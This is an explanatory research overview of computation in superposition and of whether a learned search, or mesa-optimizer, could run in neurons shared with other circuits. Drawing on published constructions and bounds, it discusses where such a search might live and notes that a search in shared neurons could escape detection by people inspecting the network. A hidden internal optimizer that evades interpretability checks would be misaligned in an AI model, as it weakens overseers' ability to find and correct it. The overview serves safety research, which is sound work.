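# Computation in superposition and whether a multi-step search could run in shared neurons

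## What it would mean for a search to share neurons

Computation in superposition means computing more functions in a layer of an artificial neural network than the layer has neurons. Each neuron takes part in several functions, and this sharing introduces some error. Researchers have proved that certain kinds of circuit can share neurons in this way, have built small networks by hand that do it, and have looked for it in trained networks. The question here is whether a search (a procedure that generates candidate plans or answers, evaluates them and selects among them) could run in neurons that also serve other functions, or would need its own. The proofs are about circuits in general, so their implications for a search have to be inferred.

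### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. In this literature that function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of a layer are called its activations. A layer of 50 neurons has 50 activations, which together form a vector, or point, in a 50-dimensional space.

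A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that the network represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a wall to the left". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in the activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Sometimes a direction lines up with a single neuron, which makes that neuron easy to interpret. This seems to be rare in large language models, and many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things.

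A 50-dimensional space has room for at most 50 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. A network that represents more features than that has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active. Interference is low when features are sparse, with only a few active on any one input. A neuron that responds to several features is weak evidence of superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if two perpendicular feature directions are each aligned with one neuron, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular.

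The smallest example has two features, each either 0 or 1, and one dimension. The network stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂, so the features point in opposite directions along one line. It reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Active features | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | correct |
| first only | 1 | 1 | 0 | correct |
| second only | −1 | 0 | 1 | correct |
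| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | both missed |

Only the last row is wrong. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the last row has probability p², and the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always reporting the other as absent has an expected squared error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and much better for rare features. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. Sharing needs the nonlinearity to achieve this. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best purely linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

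Training does find this solution. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on the two-feature problem, varying how sparse the features were and how much the second one mattered to the loss. Depending on those settings, the networks ignored a feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored the pair in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Wider layers have far more room for sharing, since the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

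### Storing a feature and computing a new one

So far the network has only stored and retrieved values, but to compute, it has to produce new ones. A circuit is a set of weights and neurons that together compute one function. The post *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes an example small enough to check by hand, in which a network must determine whether a first name and a last name belong to the same famous person. Each first name gets a score, and the matching last name gets the negative of that score: Babe +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, Michael +3 and Jordan −3. One neuron computes the ReLU of the sum of the two scores, and another computes the ReLU of the sum's negative. For Babe Ruth the sum is 0, so both neurons output zero. For Peyton Ruth it is 1, so the first neuron fires, which counts as a vote for "not famous".

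Two neurons do the checking for three pairs, and adding more pairs requires only more scores. The scheme works only on one name at a time, because interference also occurs in computation. If "Peyton Jordan" and "Michael Manning" are presented together, their totals of −1 and +1 cancel, so both wrong pairs pass as famous.

Elhage and colleagues produced this kind of sharing by training networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so computing it without sharing takes two neurons per feature, or 200 in total. When the features were sparse enough, the networks approximated the absolute values of more features than the hidden layer had neurons. Neurons that serve several circuits in this way are shared neurons. A circuit has dedicated capacity if some neurons or activation dimensions serve only that circuit.

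### Search, and why training might produce it

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on internal structure, not results. A bottle cap is therefore not an optimizer, even though its designer optimized it to keep water in a bottle.

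In this sense, training is itself a search through a network's possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer. If it produces a network that runs a search of its own, they call that network a mesa-optimizer. They apply the term to the whole network because of the algorithm it runs, and they warn against picturing a small agent inside it. The term therefore doesn't specify where in the weights the search happens.

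People disagree about how much a procedure must do to count as search. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) observes that the undisputed examples, such as the tree searches in game-playing programs, generate candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to refine the set. The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats search as a matter of degree, with a program being more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best. According to the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the word much more broadly, for any general method of problem solving. The narrow sense is easier to tie to neurons, since the candidates, scores and choice must each be represented somewhere in the network.

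Networks might learn to search because training methods tend to favour simpler solutions among those that perform well. When a task needs very complicated behaviour, a procedure that works out the behaviour when needed can be simpler than the behaviour stored outright. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training on a single long maze. The description of a turn-by-turn route grows with the maze, whereas a general path-finding procedure has a fairly short description. If training selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it may produce a network that uses the general procedure and can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one. Chess and Go are similar, because tree search guided by heuristics plays well across a vast number of positions.

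Their companion argument concerns variety, and they put it as a formula. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can apply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of policies still in play. The trained network performs x bits for itself on each input, and building a network capable of that costs training f(x) bits. Training must spread what remains over all N situations, while x counts in full every time. Each situation therefore receives

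(P − f(x))/N + x.

One more bit of x adds 1 and subtracts f′(x)/N, so adding search helps as long as f′(x) is smaller than N. A more varied environment favors building in more search. Hubinger and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

They also give reasons why training might not produce a search. A penalty on running time would favour heuristics that training has worked out in advance, and they conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a model in small steps, so it may never reach a search if a partial search is no better than none. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* adds that ordinary training fixes the amount of computation beforehand and looks for the best use of it, so a search would take up computation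 and memory that better heuristics could have used. The essay makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. These arguments seem to justify looking for learned search, especially in mazes and games, but are far from enough to predict that language models contain it.

A search with a short description may still need a large circuit. A programmer can write an evaluation function once and call it many times, but in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the layers usually have separate weights. A network that needs the function at several depths therefore has to learn it several times, as NicholasKees and janus note. Training might compress a policy into a search and still give that search plenty of neurons to itself. The same pressure to compress could also lead the search to share neurons, since a network of fixed size does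 better the more it fits in, but this is a guess about training that nobody has derived from the compression argument.

People who inspect a network might be able to find, study and switch off a search that runs in its own set of neurons. A search in shared neurons would be spread across neurons that also serve other functions, so they couldn't identify it from any single neuron.

### Machinery, candidates and criterion

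The claim that a search is "in superposition" is ambiguous because a search has several parts. A network that plans a route through a maze, for example, might compress any of them.

A search's machinery consists of the weights and neurons that extend a path, score it and compare it with others. Compressing the machinery means doing those operations in neurons that other circuits also use. This is computation in superposition in the full sense, and it is the main subject of the question about shared neurons.

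The candidates are the paths a search is considering at one moment. A single activation vector could store several of them as overlapping directions, but this wouldn't require shared neurons, because dedicated neurons could process the vector. Each candidate can also be compressed. Chess masters remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit, and NicholasKees and janus suggest that a learned search may similarly use pointers into an internal vocabulary instead of complete plans. The more compressed a representation is, the more it looks like noise to an observer. Some candidates may not be plans at all. A chess player, for example, can search over threats, each of which rules out many moves at once.

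The criterion is whatever makes one path better than another. In A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, the user supplies the target as a coordinate. A general-purpose search must similarly accept its target as an input, so the network could hold the criterion in its activations like any other feature. A search that only ever has one target could instead have the criterion spread through its weights. NicholasKees and janus lean towards thinking the target is separable, arguing that modular systems cope better with change, but they concede that nobody knows what form a target takes in a learned search.

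Evidence about one of these parts does not apply to the others. Finding five candidate paths superposed in one vector would show something about how the paths are stored, but the neurons that extend and score them may still do nothing else.

### Serial steps and constant activity

Two properties make the machinery of a search harder to pack into shared neurons than, say, a circuit that recognises one person's name.

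A search consists of serial steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. It must generate a candidate before scoring it and score candidates before choosing one, and it repeats this cycle to look further ahead. In shared neurons, every result contains some interference. If a value that should be 0 comes out as 0.1, the next step computes with 0.1, and over many steps the errors can grow large enough to make the answer wrong. Error correction pushes noisy values back towards their intended values before the next step uses them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) includes error-correction layers in its design for deep circuits. In a transformer, information moves only upwards from layer to layer within a single prediction, so the number of layers limits the number of serial steps. Adding error correction may therefore leave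 too few layers for the search itself. Recurrent networks can run more serial steps because they carry results from one time step to the next, and Hubinger and colleagues count that ability among the conditions that favour learned search.

The other property is constant activity. Sharing works because circuits in the same neurons seldom run at the same time. A search that ran on every input would interfere with each circuit that shares its neurons whenever that circuit was active, and the circuit would interfere with the search. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the first feature is active with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂. The loss is 2p₁p₂ if they share the dimension and p₂ if only the first feature uses it, so sharing is worse once p₁ passes one half, however rare the second feature is. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and many more ways to arrange features,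 so this threshold doesn't apply to them. The harm comes from values that change from input to input, since a bias could subtract values that were always the same.

The assumption that a search would be active on every input needs testing. The argument from variety gives it some support, since search is most useful where most inputs are new. But a network might search only in difficult positions and use stored heuristics in familiar ones, or it might contain many narrow searches instead of one general one, and then each search could be as sparse as the circuits around it.

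## Proofs about Boolean circuits in shared neurons

A Boolean circuit consists of layers of logic gates that operate on values of 0 or 1. Each gate takes one or two values from the layer before and outputs a new one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Boolean circuits can carry out any computation with a fixed number of steps, including a search, so a proof about all circuits of some type also covers any search those circuits can carry out. Hänni and colleagues show how a network can run a circuit wider than itself, provided few of the circuit's values are 1 at any moment. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a limit on how far a network can share its neurons in this way and give a construction that comes close to that limit.

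### Computing every AND in one layer

Suppose a layer receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to compute the AND of every pair. The obvious way uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x + y − 1) equals the AND of x and y. For 1,000 inputs, that takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues can do this with far fewer, using a construction they call the universal AND.

It connects inputs to neurons at random. Each input has the same small probability p of connecting to each neuron. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron outputs 0 if at most one of its inputs is active, 1 if two are active, 2 if three are, and so on. No neuron is assigned to a particular pair of inputs. To read the AND of inputs A and B, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

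With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, about 100 neurons connect to both members of any given pair of inputs, since 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100. In this example, inputs A, B and C are active and all others are 0.

| Pair | Total at the pair's neurons, after the bias | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, plus 1 more if the neuron also connects to C | 1.10 | 1 |
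| A and D | 0, plus 1 for each of B and C that it connects to | 0.20 | 0 |
| D and E | −1, plus 1 for each of A, B and C that it connects to | 0.03 | 0 |

In the last row, a neuron has a nonzero output only if it connects to at least two of the three active inputs, which happens about 3% of the time. Individual readings differ from these averages by a few hundredths because each reading averages only roughly 100 neurons. A cut-off at one half will almost certainly give the right answer for all 499,500 pairs.

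The scheme works only when few inputs are active. With eleven active, A-and-D reads 1.0 on average, the same as A-and-B when only A and B are active, so no fixed cut-off can distinguish the two cases. Reducing p to 0.01 would let the scheme tolerate about ten times as many active inputs. But then only one neuron in 10,000 connects to both members of a pair, so keeping 100 neurons per pair takes a million neurons, twice as many as the obvious solution. The number of neurons needed grows with the square of the number of active inputs the scheme must tolerate.

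The total number of inputs, m, matters much less. None of the averages in the table depends on it, because an inactive input adds nothing to any neuron. More inputs only mean more pairs, which makes it more likely that some pair has unusually few neurons or unusually bad overlaps. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for fixed s and ε and large m, there is a single layer from which every AND can be read to within ε whenever at most s inputs are active. Their proof chooses p so that every pair has enough neurons, which gives a width of order log⁸ m/ε².

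This grows much more slowly than m²/2, but it starts very high. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. The obvious solution, one neuron per pair, would take 5 × 10¹¹ neurons. If the permitted error is 0.1, the formula taken at face value gives five times as many. The small example shows that the construction can do much better than this, so the weakness is mostly in the guarantee. But the theorem covers only the limit of very large m, so what a network of realistic size can do has to be calculated or simulated.

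### Inputs that already overlap

In the example, each input arrived separately. In a deep network, a layer's inputs come from an earlier layer that may also represent more features than it has neurons, so Hänni and colleagues adapt the universal AND to inputs in superposition. They give each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others, estimate each feature's value by reading along its direction, and send the estimates through the same random connections. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can do them together, and the activations never have to contain all m estimates.

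The paper contains two different figures for the width this needs. It is about m^(2/3) in the abstract and about √m in the theorem, both up to logarithmic factors. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, that is the difference between a million features and a hundred million. A rough calculation leads to the abstract's figure. Write n for the number of neurons. Random directions in n dimensions overlap by about 1/√n, so each estimate of an absent feature is wrong by about that much. A neuron connects to a fraction of roughly 1/√n of the features, so it adds up m/√n such errors. Their signs are random and they partly cancel, which leaves a total of about

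√(m/√n) × 1/√n = √m / n^(3/4).

This is small only if n is above m^(2/3). The proof sketch for √m mentions careful tracking of the error terms but doesn't include it.

A corollary in the same paper goes further and allows m to be any fixed power of n. It uses a different layer, which applies random weights directly to the activation vector instead of estimating each feature separately, so absent features add nothing to a neuron's total. The three figures matter less for a computation with many steps, because it has to remove errors along the way. The method Hänni and colleagues give for removing them again needs m to stay below about n^(3/2), so m^(2/3) is the figure to use for anything longer than one step.

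They show that if all the weights of a sufficiently wide layer are drawn from a normal distribution and the biases are zero, every pairwise AND can be read from the layer's outputs with an error of about 1/√n. The AND of inputs A and B is read by adding the outputs of neurons where the weights from A and B have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of neurons where the signs differ. If B is inactive, its weights don't affect any output, so the two groups of neurons have the same average output and the total is near zero. If both inputs are active, matching weights reinforce each other and opposite weights partly cancel. With only A and B active and weights of standard deviation 1, the neurons with matching signs output about 0.80 on average and the others about 0.33, and the difference, suitably scaled, gives the AND.

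This layer is untrained, and later parts of the network need not use the ANDs it computes. Researchers often test for a feature with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's activations. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe for a combination of features is weak evidence that the network uses that combination.

They also set a demanding standard for having computed something. A fixed weighted sum of the activations must come within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. A weaker and more common test requires only that some threshold on a weighted sum separate the inputs that have the feature from those that lack it. Features that pass only the weaker test are unreliable for further computation, since the weighted sum may be arbitrarily close to the threshold on some inputs. Hänni and colleagues state a theorem that two features can each be separable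 while no single ReLU layer, however wide, makes their AND separable.

The example in their proof sketch needs a small correction. It uses the points (x, y) of a square, with one feature for x > 0 and another for y > 0. The AND of these two features is separable after all, because the smaller of x and y is positive exactly when both are, and a ReLU layer can compute the smaller value as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y). The theorem does hold if one of the features also includes zero, as in y ≥ 0. Both versions are difficult in practice because circuits in shared neurons always have some error, and at a point where x is 0.001, an error of 0.002 can reverse the answer.

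### From one step to many

A single layer can compute a short circuit all at once, because any function of a few Boolean values is a weighted sum of the values, their ANDs and a constant. For example, the OR of x and y is x + y − AND(x, y). To compute ANDs of three or more inputs, Hänni and colleagues make the connections denser and lower the bias, so that a neuron fires only when enough of its inputs are active. In a circuit with L layers of two-input gates, one output can depend on 2^L inputs (1,024 for ten layers). The width of the single layer grows exponentially with L and soon becomes impractical, so longer circuits need a network with more layers.

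Universal ANDs are hard to stack because a layer with m inputs has about m²/2 pairs, and the next layer couldn't take in all of those and combine them in pairs again. Hänni and colleagues therefore compute only the ANDs that the circuit needs, about m of them. They choose a random set of neurons for each AND and connect both of its inputs to that set. Each neuron belongs to the sets of many different ANDs, so the neurons are still shared.

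The other problem is the build-up of errors, which could grow exponentially with the number of layers. An error-correction layer prevents this by encoding the same m values afresh, with less error. Every feature has a random set of about √(n/s) neurons and a random sign, +1 or −1, for each neuron in the set. The layer estimates which features are active, and each active feature adds its signs to its neurons. If the estimates were perfect, each neuron would receive a whole number. In practice it receives a whole number plus some error. A staircase-shaped function then rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. ReLUs can build each step of the staircase. The function

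3 × [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)],

for example, is 0 for every x up to 1/3 and 1 for every x from 2/3 upwards. An error smaller than 1/3 therefore disappears completely.

Rounding fails at a neuron if the errors there add up to more than 1/3. It also gives a wrong value if three or more active features meet at one neuron and push the total beyond 2 or −2. A few of these collisions do little harm, because each feature is spread over many neurons. Some error remains after the correction because different features share neurons, so reading one feature picks up traces of others. This remaining error is about √(s/n), up to a logarithmic factor. It doesn't depend on the size of the incoming error, as long as that was small enough to round away, so the error returns to the same level after every correction. Gates in digital electronics similarly restore a slightly wrong voltage to a definite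 high or low.

The size of m is limited because the output of one correction must be accurate enough for the next. For a fixed number of active features, the incoming error must be below about n^(1/4)/√m, and the outgoing error is about 1/√n. The outgoing error is below that limit only if m is below n^(3/2).

Hänni and colleagues prove their main result by alternating AND layers with correction layers. A network of width m^(2/3) × s², up to logarithmic factors, and depth 2L can run any circuit of width m and depth L, where L may be as large as any fixed power of m. At most s of the circuit's values may be 1 at any layer, including the intermediate ones. The network gives correct results on all but a small fraction of the inputs that meet this condition, and that fraction shrinks faster than any power of 1/m.

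Because of the factor s², the saving is large only when few values are active at a time. In a circuit a million values wide, m^(2/3) is 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 90,000 neurons if three values are active at a time, which is a large saving. If ten are active, it gives a million, and the network is as wide as the circuit. The saving disappears once s reaches about the sixth root of m, so this limit rises only slowly as circuits get wider. Correction also takes up half the layers, so a network of fixed depth can run only half as many steps.

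The evidence for this theorem is weaker than for the single-layer results. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. The appendix contains unfinished sentences and, in a section on a related construction, a reminder to check whether a bound is correct. The rounding step is easy to verify by hand, so the exact exponents and conditions are more doubtful than the claim that errors can be removed at all.

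A more basic restriction is that every value in the circuit must be 0 or 1. Rounding works because the correct total at each neuron is a whole number. It can't correct small errors in a continuous value, such as a candidate plan's score, which could just as well be 0.37 as 0.38, unless the network encodes that value in binary digits. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may use features that are continuous or not sparse. If a network does correct errors, small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output up to some point. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus of this kind in GPT-2 small, an early language model, which Hänni and colleagues count as weak evidence of error correction in practice.

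### A limit on computing that does not apply to storing

A layer can store exponentially many features, but Adler and Shavit prove that, for the tasks they study, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

The proof counts the functions that one network architecture must be able to compute. Suppose a fixed architecture can output some list of m′ ANDs in any order when only its parameters are changed. Each order is a different function, so each needs a different parameter setting. Three ANDs, for example, have six orders and need at least six settings. In general, m′ ANDs have m′! orders, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′.

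For a million ANDs, this comes to about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million parameters at eight bits each. That is one square weight matrix for about 1,500 neurons. No single narrower matrix at the same precision could compute a million ANDs in whatever order was asked for. In general, n neurons have n² weights between one layer and the next. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are both fixed, n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′), so m′ can be at most of order n²/log n.

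The count makes no assumption about activation functions or how the parameters determine the output, so it holds for any kind of network and even for programs that aren't networks. It also holds when the network makes some mistakes. Adler and Shavit allow it to be wrong on any fixed fraction of the test inputs below one half, and consider only orders that differ from one another on more than twice that fraction of inputs. The network's outputs then still match the intended order more closely than any other, so the intended order can be recovered. Enough such orders exist to keep the bound at m′ log m′ bits. Shi and colleagues point out that the test inputs have to be chosen with care. On most inputs with two active values, all m′ ANDs may be false, and a network that always outputs zeros would score well. The proof therefore uses m′ inputs, each of which makes exactly one AND true.

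Adler and Shavit prove the same kind of bound for a network that only has to rearrange its inputs into a given order, so the difficulty doesn't come from the ANDs. Storing features requires few neurons because random directions are good enough, but computing requires many more because the weights have to specify which features go where. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the weights have less to specify and the bound is weaker. It falls to order m′ bits if mistakes are allowed. In most networks the order does matter, since later layers treat different outputs differently.

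The bound applies to a whole family of functions, and Adler and Shavit state that it implies no minimum for any particular function. Most members of the family need long descriptions, but some may have short ones. For example, a list that pairs each input with its neighbour follows a rule that takes only a few words to describe, whereas a random list of pairs has to be written out in full. A network that only had to perform one such rule-based function might need far fewer parameters. A particular search procedure is also a single function, so this argument sets no minimum number of neurons for it.

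The same distinction explains why the universal AND doesn't contradict the bound. With separate inputs, it computes about m²/2 ANDs in a layer whose width is only a power of log m, far below the limit of √(m′ log m′). But it always computes the same complete list, so its parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. Shi and colleagues give this as the main reason why the published widths are compatible with the bound, and add that a fair comparison would also have to account for encoding the inputs and reading the outputs. If a later layer has to select particular ANDs and use them in different ways, its weights must specify that selection and those uses.

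For language models, Adler and Shavit only suggest a lower bound. If training the same architecture on different shufflings of a text of r words always gave clearly different functions, its parameters would need at least on the order of r log r bits. They don't try to prove that the functions would always differ.

### An exact construction and its conditions

Adler and Shavit also construct a network for any list of m′ ANDs with about √m′ × log m′ neurons, which is only about √(log m′) times their lower limit. The network has a fixed number of layers, keeps both its inputs and its outputs in superposition, and makes no errors as long as at most two inputs are active at once. In the simplest case, where each input takes part in only one AND, it works as follows.

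1. Each input has a random set of neurons as its code. The network estimates the input's value by averaging over that set. An active input gives 1 and an inactive one gives a small number that shrinks as the network grows.
2. Each AND has a random code of its own, and the network sends both of its inputs to the neurons in that code. Those neurons receive about 2 if both inputs are active, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is. A bias of −1 and a ReLU turn this into 1, 0 and 0.
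3. The network averages over each AND's code, which dilutes accidental overlaps with other codes, and writes the result into a fresh random code for the next stage.
4. A thresholding step makes every value exact. It computes y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y), so that anything up to 1/4 becomes 0 and anything from 3/4 upwards becomes 1.

The averages in steps 1 and 3 involve lists with one entry per input or per AND, which are too long for a narrow network to hold. As with the universal AND on overlapping inputs, the network never has to hold them. Adler and Shavit multiply the large matrices together beforehand, and the network uses only the products, which have n rows and n columns. The codes are random, so a particular draw may fail, but the builder can test it on every pair of inputs and draw again if necessary. The finished network is then correct every time. Its outputs are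 exact, so no error accumulates and any number of these networks can run one after another.

Adler and Shavit describe each AND's code as a dedicated channel, although different ANDs' codes share neurons. With a million ANDs, each neuron belongs to about a thousand codes. Adler and Shavit also report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

The general case is harder because some inputs take part in many ANDs. Adler and Shavit define the feature influence of an input as the number of outputs that can change when the input changes. An input connects to the neurons in the codes of all the ANDs it takes part in, so an influential input connects to many neurons. When two influential inputs are active together, they both connect by chance to many neurons outside their own AND's code, and each of those neurons fires wrongly. The codes work as long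 as no input influences more than the fourth root of m′, the number of outputs. For a million outputs, that limit is about 32.

Inputs above that threshold need another method. Each receives a single random code, however many ANDs it takes part in, and the network reads an AND from the neurons where two codes overlap, as in the universal AND. This is feasible because there can't be many such inputs. A million ANDs have two million places for inputs, so at most about 63,000 inputs can each fill more than 32 of them. ANDs that combine an influential input with an ordinary one require a third method, which includes a special gate to detect when two influential inputs are active at once. Adler and Shavit give each group of ANDs its own neurons so that the groups can't interfere with one another. Hänni and colleagues face the same difficulty with inputs that feed many gates in their design for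 deep circuits, and they too divide the gates into groups.

The sparsity condition is also strict, because extending the construction to v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v × 2^v × log m. For ten active inputs, v × 2^v is 10,240. With a million ANDs, √m′ is 1,000, so the formula gives more than ten million neurons before the logarithms are included, which is more than one neuron per AND. The width of the design by Hänni and colleagues grows only as s² with the number of active values, s, but it grows faster with the size of the circuit. For a million values with ten active, neither formula guarantees a saving, but both are upper bounds, and a better construction might exist.

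Some limit on how many inputs are active is probably unavoidable, however. Adler and Shavit report an observation by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams about a single layer that computes m′ ANDs with any number of inputs active. Such a layer would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture if its width grew more slowly than m′/log m′. The conjecture concerns the task of searching two long lists of vectors of 0s and 1s for a pair, one from each list, that have no 1 in the same position. According to the conjecture, no algorithm is substantially faster in general than comparing all the pairs. The conjecture is unproven, but many results in complexity theory assume it. Williams's observation leaves open the case where a few values are active on every input and the others remain sparse.

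## Proofs about whole small networks inside a larger one

The proofs about Boolean circuits cover a search only if the network encodes the search's scores in binary. Another approach treats a complete small network as the unit, so the values inside each one can be continuous.

Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel sketched this approach in 2024, but their error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) fixed this with a different construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. They estimate how errors grow with the size and number of the small networks, mostly ignoring constant factors. The estimates are less rigorous than a theorem but easy to check numerically.

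### From gates to whole circuits

Suppose a large network contains many small networks, or circuits, that do unrelated tasks, and any one input needs only a few of them. If each circuit had its own neurons, the number of circuits that could fit would be proportional to the number of neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel argued that when circuits share neurons, the number is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Two consecutive layers of D neurons have D² weights between them, so doubling the width of the layers makes room for about four times as many circuits.

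The method extends the idea behind the universal AND. It copies each neuron of a small network onto several neurons of the large one, and each neuron in the large network holds copies for many small networks. If two active small networks share a neuron, the copy on that neuron is wrong, but the average over all the copies stays close to the correct value.

The large network in this version had a residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole network and to which each layer adds its output. Each circuit read its inputs from its own random directions in the stream and wrote its results back along them. Bushnaq and Mendel's equation for a layer included errors inherited from the layer before, but their estimate of the total error left out these inherited errors, which turn out to be large. To write the results back, the network summed separate readouts for all T circuits, including the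 inactive ones. Each inactive circuit's readout contained a small error from neurons it shared with active circuits, and thousands of these errors added up to a large one. Linsefors got the same noise as Bushnaq and Mendel for a single layer, but found that it grew too much from layer to layer.

If nothing suppresses the errors, they grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, where d is the width of a circuit and Td is the number of neurons per layer that the circuits would need without sharing. Sharing saves neurons only when Td is larger than D, which makes this factor greater than 1. Any network that gains from sharing neurons over many layers therefore needs to suppress errors.

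### How the repaired construction works

The repaired version has no residual stream. The large network is a plain stack of layers with D neurons each, and every circuit has the same number of layers as the network, with d neurons in each. If D = 10,000, d = 10 and there are T = 10,000 circuits, the circuits would need 100,000 neurons per layer without sharing, ten times as many as the network has.

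Linsefors and Bushnaq divide each layer of the large network into d blocks, which gives ten blocks of 1,000 neurons in the example. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second neuron into the second block, and so on. This prevents neurons of the same circuit, which are often active together, from ever sharing a neuron of the large network.

Within a block, each circuit gets S neurons, which all hold copies of the same value. With S = 5, each circuit uses 50 of the 10,000 neurons in a layer, and each neuron is used by 50 circuits. Any two circuits may share at most one neuron per block, so one circuit can corrupt at most one of another's five copies.

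To satisfy this rule, Linsefors and Bushnaq give each circuit evenly spaced neurons, such as every 7th or every 11th neuron from some starting point. Circuits with the same spacing share no neurons. If each set has five neurons, sets with spacings of 7 and 11 can share at most one, because sharing two would require a multiple of 7 up to 28 to equal a multiple of 11 up to 44, and none does. The procedure uses prime factors to find many compatible spacings.

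The rule also limits S, because no two circuits can share a pair of neurons. A block of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs, so 10,000 circuits can have at most 49 pairs each. Ten neurons form 45 pairs and eleven form 55, so S can be at most 10. The published procedure does not reach this limit.

Two matrices describe the arrangement for each circuit t and layer l. The embedding matrix E copies each of the circuit's d values to its S neurons, and the unembedding matrix U recovers the values by averaging over those neurons. If w is the circuit's own weight matrix, the weights of the large network are

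Wˡ = Σₜ Eₜˡ wₜˡ Uₜˡ⁻¹.

From right to left, the factors in each term read a circuit's values from the previous layer, apply the circuit's weights and write the results to its neurons in the next layer. The builder adds up all T terms beforehand, so the network uses a single D × D matrix. Because E contains only 0s and 1s, copying a value never changes its sign, and the ReLU treats each copy as it would have treated the original.

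Linsefors and Bushnaq also reshuffle the sets of neurons among the circuits at every layer. Otherwise, a circuit that picked up an error from an active neighbour would still share a neuron with that neighbour in the next layer and could pass the error back. They noticed this problem only when they wrote code for the construction.

The first layer is a special case because the builder can choose where the inputs go. The input vector can already include the result of each circuit's first set of weights, placed on the right neurons, so the network doesn't have to read anything from overlapping neurons before it starts.

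### What the circuits have to satisfy

The construction relies on four assumptions.

1. The number of circuits active on any one input, z, is far below D/d.
2. Inactive circuits tolerate noise. A small error in an inactive circuit's values at one layer has no effect on its values at the next.
3. All the neurons of an inactive circuit have the value 0.
4. The weights of different circuits in the same layer are uncorrelated.

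D/d is the number of circuits that would fit without sharing neurons, which is 1,000 in the example. The first assumption therefore requires the active circuits to be few enough to fit easily without sharing. Sharing saves the space that the inactive circuits would otherwise need.

The second assumption stops the errors from growing exponentially. The total at an inactive neuron has to be somewhat below 0, because at exactly 0 any positive error would pass through the ReLU. The circuit therefore needs a negative bias, which Linsefors and Bushnaq's equations leave out. A circuit without this tolerance for small errors can get it from two extra neurons that compute an on-indicator, a value that is 1 when the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. *Rotations in Superposition*, a sequel that tests the framework on hand-coded networks, uses this method. A step function removes small errors from the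 on-indicator, and the circuit's other neurons stay at 0 unless the indicator is high enough.

The other two assumptions mainly simplify the calculation. The sequel drops the assumption of uncorrelated weights, although its new embedding requires all circuits to have the same biases in a given layer. It also adds the assumption, which it describes as necessary from the start, that an active circuit does not enlarge errors relative to its own values. An error that doubled at every layer would be sixteen times as large after four layers, even if no other circuit interfered.

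### Why inactive circuits still cause noise

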